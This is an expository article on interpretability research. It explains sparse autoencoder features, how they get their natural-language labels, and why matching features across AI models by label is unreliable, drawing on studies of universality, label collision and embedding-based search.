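# Matching features across AI models by their natural-language labels

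## Features, labels and the claim that models share them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers have given millions of these parts short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Arabic text" or "plural nouns". They often use these descriptions to compare networks, treating a part of one model and a part of another as the same if they have the same description. Whether that inference holds depends on how researchers produce the descriptions and what they mean by "the same".

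### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. To do this, it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and recomputes that list at each layer. The numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a single number in the list, and it is the smallest unit anyone could try to describe.

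Individual neurons are awkward units of analysis because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of the patterns occur together.

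If that explanation is right, the useful units include directions in the activations, meaning fixed weightings of many neurons, as well as individual neurons. A feature is a neuron or direction that responds to some pattern in the network's input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large set. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector **x** and computes how active each feature *i* is:

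$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

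The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. In a made-up example, the sum for the word "dogs" might contain 3.1 times a direction for plural nouns, 2.4 times a direction for animals and a handful of smaller terms, with thousands of other features at zero. Training reduces both the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the total of all the $f_i$, and the penalty on the total drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the few largest $f_i$.

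An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) learned 24,576 features from activation vectors of 768 numbers.

In that first small model, the features were much easier to describe than the neurons. One of the researchers on *Towards Monosemanticity* rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median for samples drawn from features was 12 out of 14. This was one rater and a single-layer model, but results like it helped make the SAE a standard tool. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) grant that simpler methods have since beaten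 SAEs at detecting a concept the researcher names in advance, and at steering a model towards one. They argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody specified. Comparing two models mostly involves finding such concepts, because the researcher does not know in advance what either model has learned.

The same model can yield different dictionaries, though. When Bricken and colleagues allowed only 512 features, one covered text in base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. When they allowed 4,096, three features covered it, one of them mainly for digits. So a feature depends on the dictionary as well as the model, and two dictionaries can differ for reasons unrelated to their models.

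The case against neurons is in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field, including Cammarata's own earlier work, had misread its famous examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, a pole being the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. A technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse and concisely describable. In a reply soon afterward, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions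 nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This result bears on how many neurons a full account would have to cover but does not test the 90 percent figure. The dispute matters less than one might expect for comparisons between models, because researchers label neurons in much the same way as SAE features, and two neurons can just as easily get the same label.

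### How a feature gets its label

A label is the short natural-language description that a person or a language model gives to a feature. To produce one, researchers run the model that contains the feature over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and show the passages where it is most active to the labeller, who writes the description.

People labelled features by hand at first, which is impractical for a dictionary of a hundred thousand features. Automated interpretation uses a language model instead. It goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a version for SAEs. They recorded feature activations over 10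 million tokens of text. For each feature, they then gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed, and asked for a short interpretation. They estimate the cost at 200 dollars per million features.

One of their features is active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Other labels are much shorter. Peng and colleagues list "Something that ends in 'it'" and "Byzantine Empire", the latter for a feature that is active on English, French and Spanish mentions of the eastern Roman empire.

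A feature's label depends partly on which excerpts the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that a labeller shown only the strongest examples tends to write a concise, specific label that describes those examples well but misses much of the feature's remaining activity. Drawing excerpts evenly from weak to strong activations can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. Two teams could therefore give the same feature a narrow label and a broad one without either making a mistake.

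The labeller also sees only excerpts that show when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. They call such features output features and suggest labelling them by their effects, which the ordinary procedure does not do.

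### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn the same features, or the same circuits (groups of features and the weights that connect them). Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, in the vision models AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule.

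If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and apply what they learned about one model to the next. If it were mostly false, Olah and colleagues reasoned, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models especially important to society and hope that those stop changing every year. They compared this to anatomy in a world where every animal species had a completely unrelated body plan, and few people would study anything beyond humans and a couple of domestic animals.

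Bricken and colleagues add a reason specific to SAEs. A dictionary might reflect quirks of the method that produced it. If the same feature keeps appearing when researchers start from a different model, that is some evidence that it isn't just an accident of one training run, although a method can also repeat the same error every time.

"Separately trained" models may differ in training setting, size, architecture, or the language or kind of data they were trained on, and Wang and colleagues treat universality across each of these as distinct. Evidence for one kind does not carry over to the rest. Bricken and colleagues compared two models that had the same design and training text and differed only in their random starting values, and they described this as the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

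Testing any of these versions requires a way to tell whether a feature in one model is the same as a feature in another. Feature numbers don't help, because they are arbitrary. Feature 2,937 in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary is active on DNA sequences, and its counterpart in their second model is number 3,680. Decoder directions can't be compared directly either, because each is a vector over its own model's neurons, and the neurons of two models need not correspond or even be equal in number. The comparison has to use something that both models have in common.

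### Three standards for calling two features the same

Features from different models can be described in the same language. A label match pairs two features because their labels are the same or similar. Once the labels exist, matching takes almost no compute and can be used on any two models.

An activation match pairs two features because they are active on the same inputs to similar degrees. To find one, the researcher has to run both models on the same texts and compare the features' activations.

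A causal match pairs two features because changing them has similar effects on their models' outputs. Researchers test for this by removing each feature from the activations (ablation) or strengthening it (steering) and seeing which predictions change.

There are reasons to expect that these kinds of match will not always agree. A label summarizes some of a feature's activations, so a label match is at best a rough activation match that ignores whatever the label leaves out. Labels can also fail to match when two labellers describe the same feature in different words. Even features with matching activations may not be the same. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features.

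Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that observation supports claims of association, but a claim about what a component does to the output needs an intervention. Automated labels rest on observation, so a label may predict very well when a feature will be active on new text without confirming anything about its causal role. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently when someone brings a magnet near.

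A label can miss what a neuron adds to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the correct output is the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John".

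An invented example illustrates how the standards differ. Feature A in one model and feature B in another are both labeled "plural nouns". Feature A is active on plural nouns that are the subject of a sentence, and it raises the probability of "are". Feature B is active on plural nouns in scientific text, and it raises the probability of technical words.

| Text, with the plural noun in italics | Feature A | Feature B |
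|---|---|---|
| The *neighbours* … | active | off |
| She fed the *horses* | off | off |
| We measured the *isotopes* | off | active |
| The *enzymes* … | active | active |

In the excerpts used to label feature A, the emphasised words include "neighbours" and "enzymes". For feature B, they include "isotopes" and "enzymes". All of these words are plural nouns, so both features get the label "plural nouns" and count as a match. A more careful labeller might have written "plural subjects" for feature A, but "plural nouns" is not wrong.

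Suppose that a sample of text contains 100 plural nouns. Feature A is active on the 40 that are subjects, and feature B is active on the 20 that appear in scientific text. Both are active on the 8 nouns that meet both conditions, out of 52 that activate at least one feature. Neither feature is active on the other 48, although the label fits those nouns too. With so little overlap, the pair would not count as an activation match.

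The two features differ even more in their effects. Strengthening feature A after "The keys to the cabinet" makes the first model more likely to continue with "are" and less likely to continue with "is", and removing it could cause agreement errors. Strengthening feature B makes words like "assay" and "spectra" more likely in the second model but doesn't affect its grammar. The pair therefore counts as a shared feature when features are matched by label, but not when they are matched by activations or effects.

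The details of the example come from real annotations. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models, and found that 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns". This is a case of label collision, in which distinct features carry the same label. The annotators' notes mention scientific contexts for some of these features and the prediction of "are" and "were" for others.

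## How features are paired by their labels

Researchers match features by label largely for practical reasons, even though distinct features can have the same label. Labeling a dictionary of 24,576 features costs only about five dollars at the rate Paulo and colleagues estimate, and the website Neuronpedia already publishes labels for many open models.

Comparing features by their labels instead of their activations also avoids a problem that arises when models divide the same input differently. Language models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "isotopes" as a single token and another splits it into "isot" and "opes", the two models have no common list of positions at which to compare their features. The same problem occurs when image models divide a picture into different numbers of patches.

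There are four main ways to match features by label:

| Method | What goes in | What decides a match | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Images that activate a neuron in each network | A person gives both neurons the same name | A named type of feature and the networks that have it |
| Fixed vocabulary | Activations on images in which people have marked known concepts | Both neurons fit the same concept best, above a threshold | A list of concepts for each network |
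| Text embeddings | Two sets of written labels, or one set and a search phrase | High cosine similarity | A ranked list of candidates |
| Language-model judge | A pair of written labels | The judge answers that they mean the same | A yes or no for each pair |

### Visual inspection

The simplest method is for a person to look at what activates a neuron in each network and decide whether it is the same thing. Olah and colleagues used this method to find two types of detector in four vision networks. One type, the curve detector, is active on a curved line or edge at a particular angle. They named the other the high-low frequency detector, which is active where fine detail borders a smooth area, as when a sharply focused object stands against a blurred background.

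Olah and colleagues had much better evidence for InceptionV1 than for the other networks. They gave seven arguments that its curve detectors really detect curves. They generated images that activate the neurons as strongly as possible, collected the photographs that do so, and tried artificial curves of many angles and radii. When they rotated photographs, one detector switched off as the next switched on. They also traced how the network's weights build the detectors from earlier neurons and which later neurons use them, and they set the weights of a replacement by hand. For the other networks, they showed examples of the detectors. They also reported seeing both types in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of the more object-centred ImageNet. So they tested the name "curve detector" thoroughly in one network and applied it to the others mainly because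 the neurons looked alike.

A follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), has stronger evidence for the second type. It pairs detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the residual network ResNetV2-50 with their closest counterparts among 15 such neurons in InceptionV1. All of them are between 29 and 33 percent of the way through their networks, and each network's detectors together cover every orientation. In InceptionV1, their input comes mostly from two groups of earlier neurons, one active on fine textures and the other on smooth ones. Each detector adds the first group and subtracts the second on one side of its field of view, and does the reverse on the other side. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 revealed the same two components, so these neurons match in construction as well as appearance, which a shared label doesn't usually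 guarantee.

A hurried labeller might have called the high-low frequency detectors in the same article "object boundary" detectors, because many of the photographs that activate them most show the edge of an object. But they are also active where the texture changes within a single object, such as between the brushed metal of an MP3 player and its shiny screen. InceptionV1 also has true boundary detectors, one layer later. With the wrong label, a high-low frequency detector in one network would match a boundary detector in another.

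### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

Inspection by a person takes too long for networks with thousands of neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the person's judgement with a calculation. They assembled Broden, a collection of images annotated for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that show the concept. A pixel can have several annotations, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

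A neuron in these networks applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a map. For each neuron *k*, Bau and colleagues found the level $T_k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarged the map to the size of the annotations and marked the region $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ of image $\mathbf{x}$ where the activation reaches that level. If $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the region annotated with concept *c*, the score of the neuron for that concept is the intersection over union:

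$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. The sums cover only images that have some annotation of the same category as *c*, so images without texture annotations don't lower a texture detector's score. A neuron counts as a detector for *c* if its score is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

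A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size need to share only about 8 percent of their pixels to meet it, so two neurons can both be labeled "dog" while marking entirely different parts of the dogs. Bau and colleagues found that moving the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That stability supports their use of the method, which was to rank networks by interpretability, but whether a particular concept counts as present in two networks can still depend on the threshold.

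They compared networks by their number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one neuron. ResNet had the most in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a scene involves recognizing several objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input has no colour. Versions of AlexNet that started from different random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. But networks with similar numbers of detectors may detect different concepts, and even if the concepts were identical, that would not show which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other.

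*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account, adds a fifth architecture, DenseNet, and shows detectors for the same object side by side. The detectors visibly differ in what they respond to, both between networks and within a single network. For instance, one neuron in GoogLeNet is active on both horses and dogs.

Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to compare a network with a later version of itself. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, trained it further on scenes, and compared the labels of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer before and after. The label stayed the same for 139 neurons and changed for 117, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of those 117, 109 kept some resemblance to what they had detected before: 47 in shape, 31 in texture, 18 in colour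 and 13 in the type of object. A comparison by concept would treat all 117 as different, so matching with a fixed vocabulary can miss real similarities as well as produce false ones.

The vocabulary also limits the labels. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden scores badly or gets the nearest available word. The method labeled one neuron "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". High-low frequency detectors, which their discoverers had not expected to find, would probably have gone unrecognized. Human raters found 71 percent of Bau and colleagues' labels descriptive in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37 percent in its first. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 percent.

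Comparing networks this way could also make two networks that compute the same thing appear to have little in common, because one spreads its concepts across neurons. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations in one layer of AlexNet, replacing each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the rotated network can produce the same outputs as the original, but it had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. SAEs should be less vulnerable to this problem, since they search for directions instead of relying on individual neurons.

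Language has no equivalent of Broden that covers everything a large feature dictionary might contain. Some researchers sort language-model features into broad concept categories before comparing their activations, but researchers mostly use free-form labels to match individual features.

### Text embeddings and the DINOv2 case

Free-form labels are rarely identical. One labeller may write "plural nouns" and another "nouns in the plural form". To get past the wording, researchers use a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

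$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two labels' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To match two dictionaries, a researcher embeds every label, then takes each label in the first dictionary and ranks all the labels in the second by their similarity to it. Replacing the first label with a search phrase turns the procedure into a semantic search. The ranking always has a top result, even if the second model has no matching feature, so the researcher has to choose a minimum similarity for a match. A sensible cutoff depends on how similar the labels of unrelated features are by chance.

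Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used semantic search to look in one vision model for features that earlier work had found only in another. They studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. Google's Gemma 3 uses a version of the image model SigLIP as its encoder, and they trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of that encoder.

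They generated the labels by steering. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one feature's decoder direction to the activations at every position, and had Gemma 3's language model describe the image. A label made this way reflects how the feature changes the language model's description. For comparison, they also had the language model label each feature from the five images that activate it most, and tried combining the two methods.

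Steering labels did worse on most measures. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each label, and the feature was more active on them than on random photographs 67.5 percent of the time for steering labels and 79.1 percent for the better version of the labels based on top images. But labels based on top images had a characteristic error: they named the animal in the foreground when the feature responded to the background. One such label described a bird on a branch, while the steering label described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. A search for depth would miss a background feature labelled as a bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the top images came with heatmaps of the feature's activity, more than 40 percent of the resulting labels named an animal where steering had described a background.

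After discarding features with poor labels, Ferrando and colleagues had about 5,000 left, each with the best label from the three methods. They embedded these labels and searched for features reported as unique to DINOv2, an image model trained without any text. Two seemed to fit. The steering label of one describes a "blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth", and the steering label of the other describes a long, receding perspective made by converging lines. They call the finding anecdotal and present it as a demonstration of what such searches can do.

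The earlier work is by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, who did not use labels to decide which features were unique. They trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it, and the features active for one model have to reconstruct the activations of all three. To see whether a feature belongs to one model or to all, they counted how often it is active in each and computed its firing entropy:

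$$H_k = \sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{k,m}\,\log_M \frac{1}{s_{k,m}}$$

Here *M* is the number of models and $s_{k,m}$ is the share of feature *k*'s activity that occurs in model *m*. A feature active equally often in all three models scores 1, one whose activity is split evenly between two scores about 0.63, and one active in a single model scores 0. Over a thousand features scored near 1, and few scored below 0.2. The low-scoring features included some active only in DINOv2, such as those for lines that converge on a vanishing point, surfaces that slope uphill into the background, and groups of objects at different depths.

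SigLIP was one of the three models, so the two results appear to contradict each other, but both could be right. Thasarathan and colleagues looked at the final layer and Ferrando and colleagues at a middle one, and a model may represent perspective halfway through without keeping it to the end. The two studies also used different dictionaries. Only 23 percent of the features in the shared dictionary had a close counterpart in an SAE trained on SigLIP alone, so a feature could easily be missing from SigLIP's part of the shared dictionary but present in the one Ferrando and colleagues used.

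The labels may also match when the features do not. The perspective features seem alike, since both involve converging lines. The match between the depth features is less convincing. The SigLIP label describes blur, whereas the DINOv2 features respond to sloping ground and to the placement of objects. These are all cues to depth, so "depth" is a fair label for each feature, but a feature that responds to one cue need not respond to another. For example, a sharp photograph of a hillside has sloping ground but no blur. Running both models on the same images would settle whether the features match.

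Even so, the search was useful. Training the shared dictionary took about three days on one GPU, and adding a fourth model would mean training again. A text search takes seconds and can work with any model that has labels. Ferrando and colleagues also labelled the encoder of another model, InternVL3, which divides an image into 256 patches, whereas Gemma 3's encoder uses 4,096. That difference would complicate a patch-by-patch comparison of activations but would not affect a comparison of labels. A researcher can use a text search to quickly find reasons to doubt that a feature is unique and to choose which features to test next.

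### Describing one model's features with another

In 2026, a forum user tried a different comparison by having two language models describe the same feature. The experiment used natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. In each autoencoder, a verbalizer turns an activation vector into an English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards them for recovering the original vector. Although the verbalizers learned from whole activation vectors, they also describe SAE decoder directions coherently.

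The experimenter picked 45 features from an SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on topics such as war, music, cooking and medicine, and had Qwen's verbalizer describe each one. To map the features' directions into a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, the experimenter ran both models on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's. On sentences not used for the fitting, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's own activations. Gemma's verbalizer then described the 45 mapped directions.

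If mapping a feature into Gemma preserves its meaning, Gemma's and Qwen's descriptions of it should be more alike than descriptions of different features. But all verbalizer descriptions have a similar format, which somewhat raises the embedding similarity of even unrelated ones. So for each feature, the experimenter took the cosine similarity between Gemma's and Qwen's descriptions of it, then subtracted the average similarity between Gemma's description and Qwen's descriptions of the other features. The difference averaged 0.163 (95 percent confidence interval 0.118 to 0.207). It rose to 0.209 when the experimenter blended each mapped direction with an average Gemma activation before describing it. Some details changed in the mapping. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "food and recipes", but Gemma's description of it was about preparing mushrooms.

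The topics clearly carried over. But the 45 features were chosen to be diverse, so a description only had to name roughly the right subject to beat the others, and the experiment covered only one pair of models. It also did not match anything to a feature that Gemma had learned. The map takes every Qwen direction into Gemma's activation space, whether or not a dictionary trained on Gemma would contain a feature there.

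Šekrst and Geld (2026) give another reason for caution in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that training these systems checks only whether a description contains enough information to recover the vector. Such a description can still be wrong about what the vector does in the model, much as a nickname can pick out the right person without being true of them. If this argument is right, agreement between two verbalizers is evidence that they have picked out related vectors, but those vectors may do different things in their models.

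### Language-model judges

A researcher can also ask a language model whether two labels mean the same thing, instead of measuring the distance between them. This gives a yes or no, and the researcher can specify in the prompt how close the meanings have to be. It is too slow to do for every pair, since two dictionaries of 24,576 features each have about 604 million possible pairs. In practice, the researcher first needs a shortlist, which could come from embeddings or from a method that doesn't use labels.

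Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, took the second route. They wanted to follow features through the layers of a single model, so they paired features from neighbouring layers, but the judging would work the same way for features from separate models. They had developed a training method in which the features at each layer learn to predict the features at the next, and they compared it with an existing method, e2e-SAE. For each method, they sampled 50 features from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and paired each with the feature in the next layer to which the weights connect it most strongly.

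The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct described each feature based on ten passages that activate it. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then judged whether the two descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept, without being told which method had produced the pair. It answered yes for 72 percent of the pairs from the new method (36 of 50) and 48 percent of those from e2e-SAE (24 of 50). Kaneko and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They used the labels to check candidate pairs already identified from the weights, which is less demanding than using labels to find the pairs.

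The judge answered yes for only 2 percent of random pairs, so it was not agreeing with everything. But random pairs, such as a feature for the Byzantine Empire and one for words ending in "it", are easy to reject. Features that behave differently but have similar labels are harder. If both labels are "plural nouns", a judge that sees only the labels cannot tell that the features differ.

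## Why one label fits many features

How useful a label match is depends on how many features share the label. McCann counted the features per label among those labelled by hand in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

### How often labels repeat

The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels between them. For 129 features the label is unique. The other 593, or 82.1 percent, share theirs with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" is by far the commonest label, with 101 features, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36 and "promotes singular verbs" with 25. (The paper lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, which is 25 more than 722, and mentions only one duplicate. A gap that small would hardly change the result.)

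McCann reports a mean of 3.07 features per label, which is 722 divided by 235. This makes collision look milder than it is, because it averages over labels, so a label used once counts as much as "plural nouns". A researcher who wants to match a feature starts from the feature, and most features have common labels. The more relevant average is over features: how many features in the corpus carry a given feature's label, counting the feature itself? If label *a* has $n_a$ features, each of them contributes $n_a$ to the total, so the average over all *N* features is

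$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

McCann's list of the 15 commonest labels is enough to work out most of this sum:

| Features per label | Number of labels | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 10,201 |
| 36 | 1 | 1,296 |
| 25 | 1 | 625 |
| 19 | 2 | 722 |
| 18 | 3 | 972 |
| 14 | 1 | 196 |
| 13 | 1 | 169 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 8 | 1 | 64 |
| **Total** | **15** | **14,588** |

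Dividing 14,588 by 722 gives an average of 20.2 before counting the other 220 labels. Of those, 129 have one feature each, and the remaining 91 share 267 features, with at most 8 apiece. Including them raises the average to between 21.5 and 22.1, depending on how the 267 features are distributed. So a feature picked at random has a label that fits, on average, about 22 features in the corpus, not 3. "Plural nouns" accounts for 14 of the 22. Without the features that carry that label, the average would be about 9.

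### How much a label narrows the choice

McCann also measures collision in bits. One bit is the amount of information that halves a list of equally likely candidates, so picking one feature out of *N* takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If a label fits $n_a$ features, a reader who knows the label still lacks $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The information that labels supply about which feature is meant is the number of bits needed minus the average number still missing:

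$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose that of eight features, four are labelled "plural nouns", two are labelled "she", and two have unique labels. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. The label "plural nouns" leaves four candidates, so 2 bits are missing. The label "she" leaves two candidates, so 1 bit is missing. A unique label leaves one candidate, so no bits are missing. On average, 4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 bits are missing, and the labels supply the other 1.75.

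In McCann's corpus, identifying a feature takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70 percent, leaving 2.85. Since $2^{2.85}$ is about 7.2, reading a label leaves as much uncertainty, on average, as a choice among about 7 equally likely features. This is lower than 22 because averaging logarithms gives less weight to very large groups, although "plural nouns" still accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 remaining bits. The number of candidates left after reading a label varies widely, from one for a unique label to 101 for "plural nouns".

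Label collisions multiply when a researcher matches features across two models. The paper does not give the split of the "plural nouns" features between the models, but suppose that 60 were in Gemma and 41 in Pythia. Each of the 60 would match each of the 41, making 2,460 label matches, of which at most 41 could belong to a one-to-one matching.

### Whether the corpus is typical

Marks and colleagues chose which features to label by looking for those that explained how a model does particular tasks, rather than by sampling at random. Four of the tasks were about making a verb agree with its subject. In the simplest, the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". In the others, the verb comes inside a relative clause, after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). For each task, they compared sentences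 that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, estimated how much each SAE feature affected the choice of verb, and kept the features with the largest effects.

Another task was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training examples were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. The labels "she" and "he", which apply to 10 and 9 features respectively, probably come from this task.

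Marks and colleagues selected many of the features in the corpus for helping the model tell singular from plural, so it makes sense that many of the labels are about plural nouns. A whole dictionary would also have features for topics like the Byzantine Empire, and its collision rate could be much lower. Labels supply 80.9 percent of the bits needed to identify a feature in Pythia but only 61.8 percent in Gemma, which McCann attributes largely to the corpus having more Gemma features from the same conceptual region. If the choice of features can change the result that much, the 82.1 percent figure should not be applied to a whole dictionary.

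The count may be too low in another respect, because McCann treats two labels as the same only if they are identical strings. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three labels, though an embedding search or a language-model judge would probably match all 41 features with one another.

McCann also expects labels written by language models to collide more than these hand-written ones, because the experts saw more evidence about each feature than an automated labeller does. McCann has not measured this, and the opposite could be true. The hand-written labels average about three words and automated labels are often longer, so fewer automated labels should be identical word for word, even if many have nearly the same meaning.

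### The same label in different layers

Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer. McCann argues that features in different layers cannot be the same feature in any standard sense, because each SAE feature belongs to one layer. If so, each of these 60 labels applies to at least two distinct features.

Each layer in these models reads the residual stream, a running vector, and adds its output to it. If an early layer adds a direction for plural nouns and later layers don't change it, the direction will still be there many layers later. At each layer of Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output (attention moves information between tokens) and the MLP output (the MLP processes each token separately). The residual-stream SAEs at different layers could each learn a feature for the same direction, and an annotator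 would reasonably give all those features the same label.

Several studies have found features that persist across layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, recorded SAE feature activations in GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens and correlated the features of neighbouring layers. They followed one feature for panic through six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at each step. Although the feature barely changed, it received six different automated labels, which is the reverse of label collision. In one layer the label was "instances of the word 'panic'", in the next it was about words for fear or distress, and in the one after that it was about urgency or crisis.

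In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues paired each feature in Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models in McCann's corpus, with the feature in the preceding layer whose decoder direction was most similar. After layer 18, most active features appeared to come from the layer before, and few were new. Removing the most similar earlier feature switched off the later one much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B whose decoder direction steers the model about as strongly when added at earlier layers, as one would expect if the layers in between simply pass it on.

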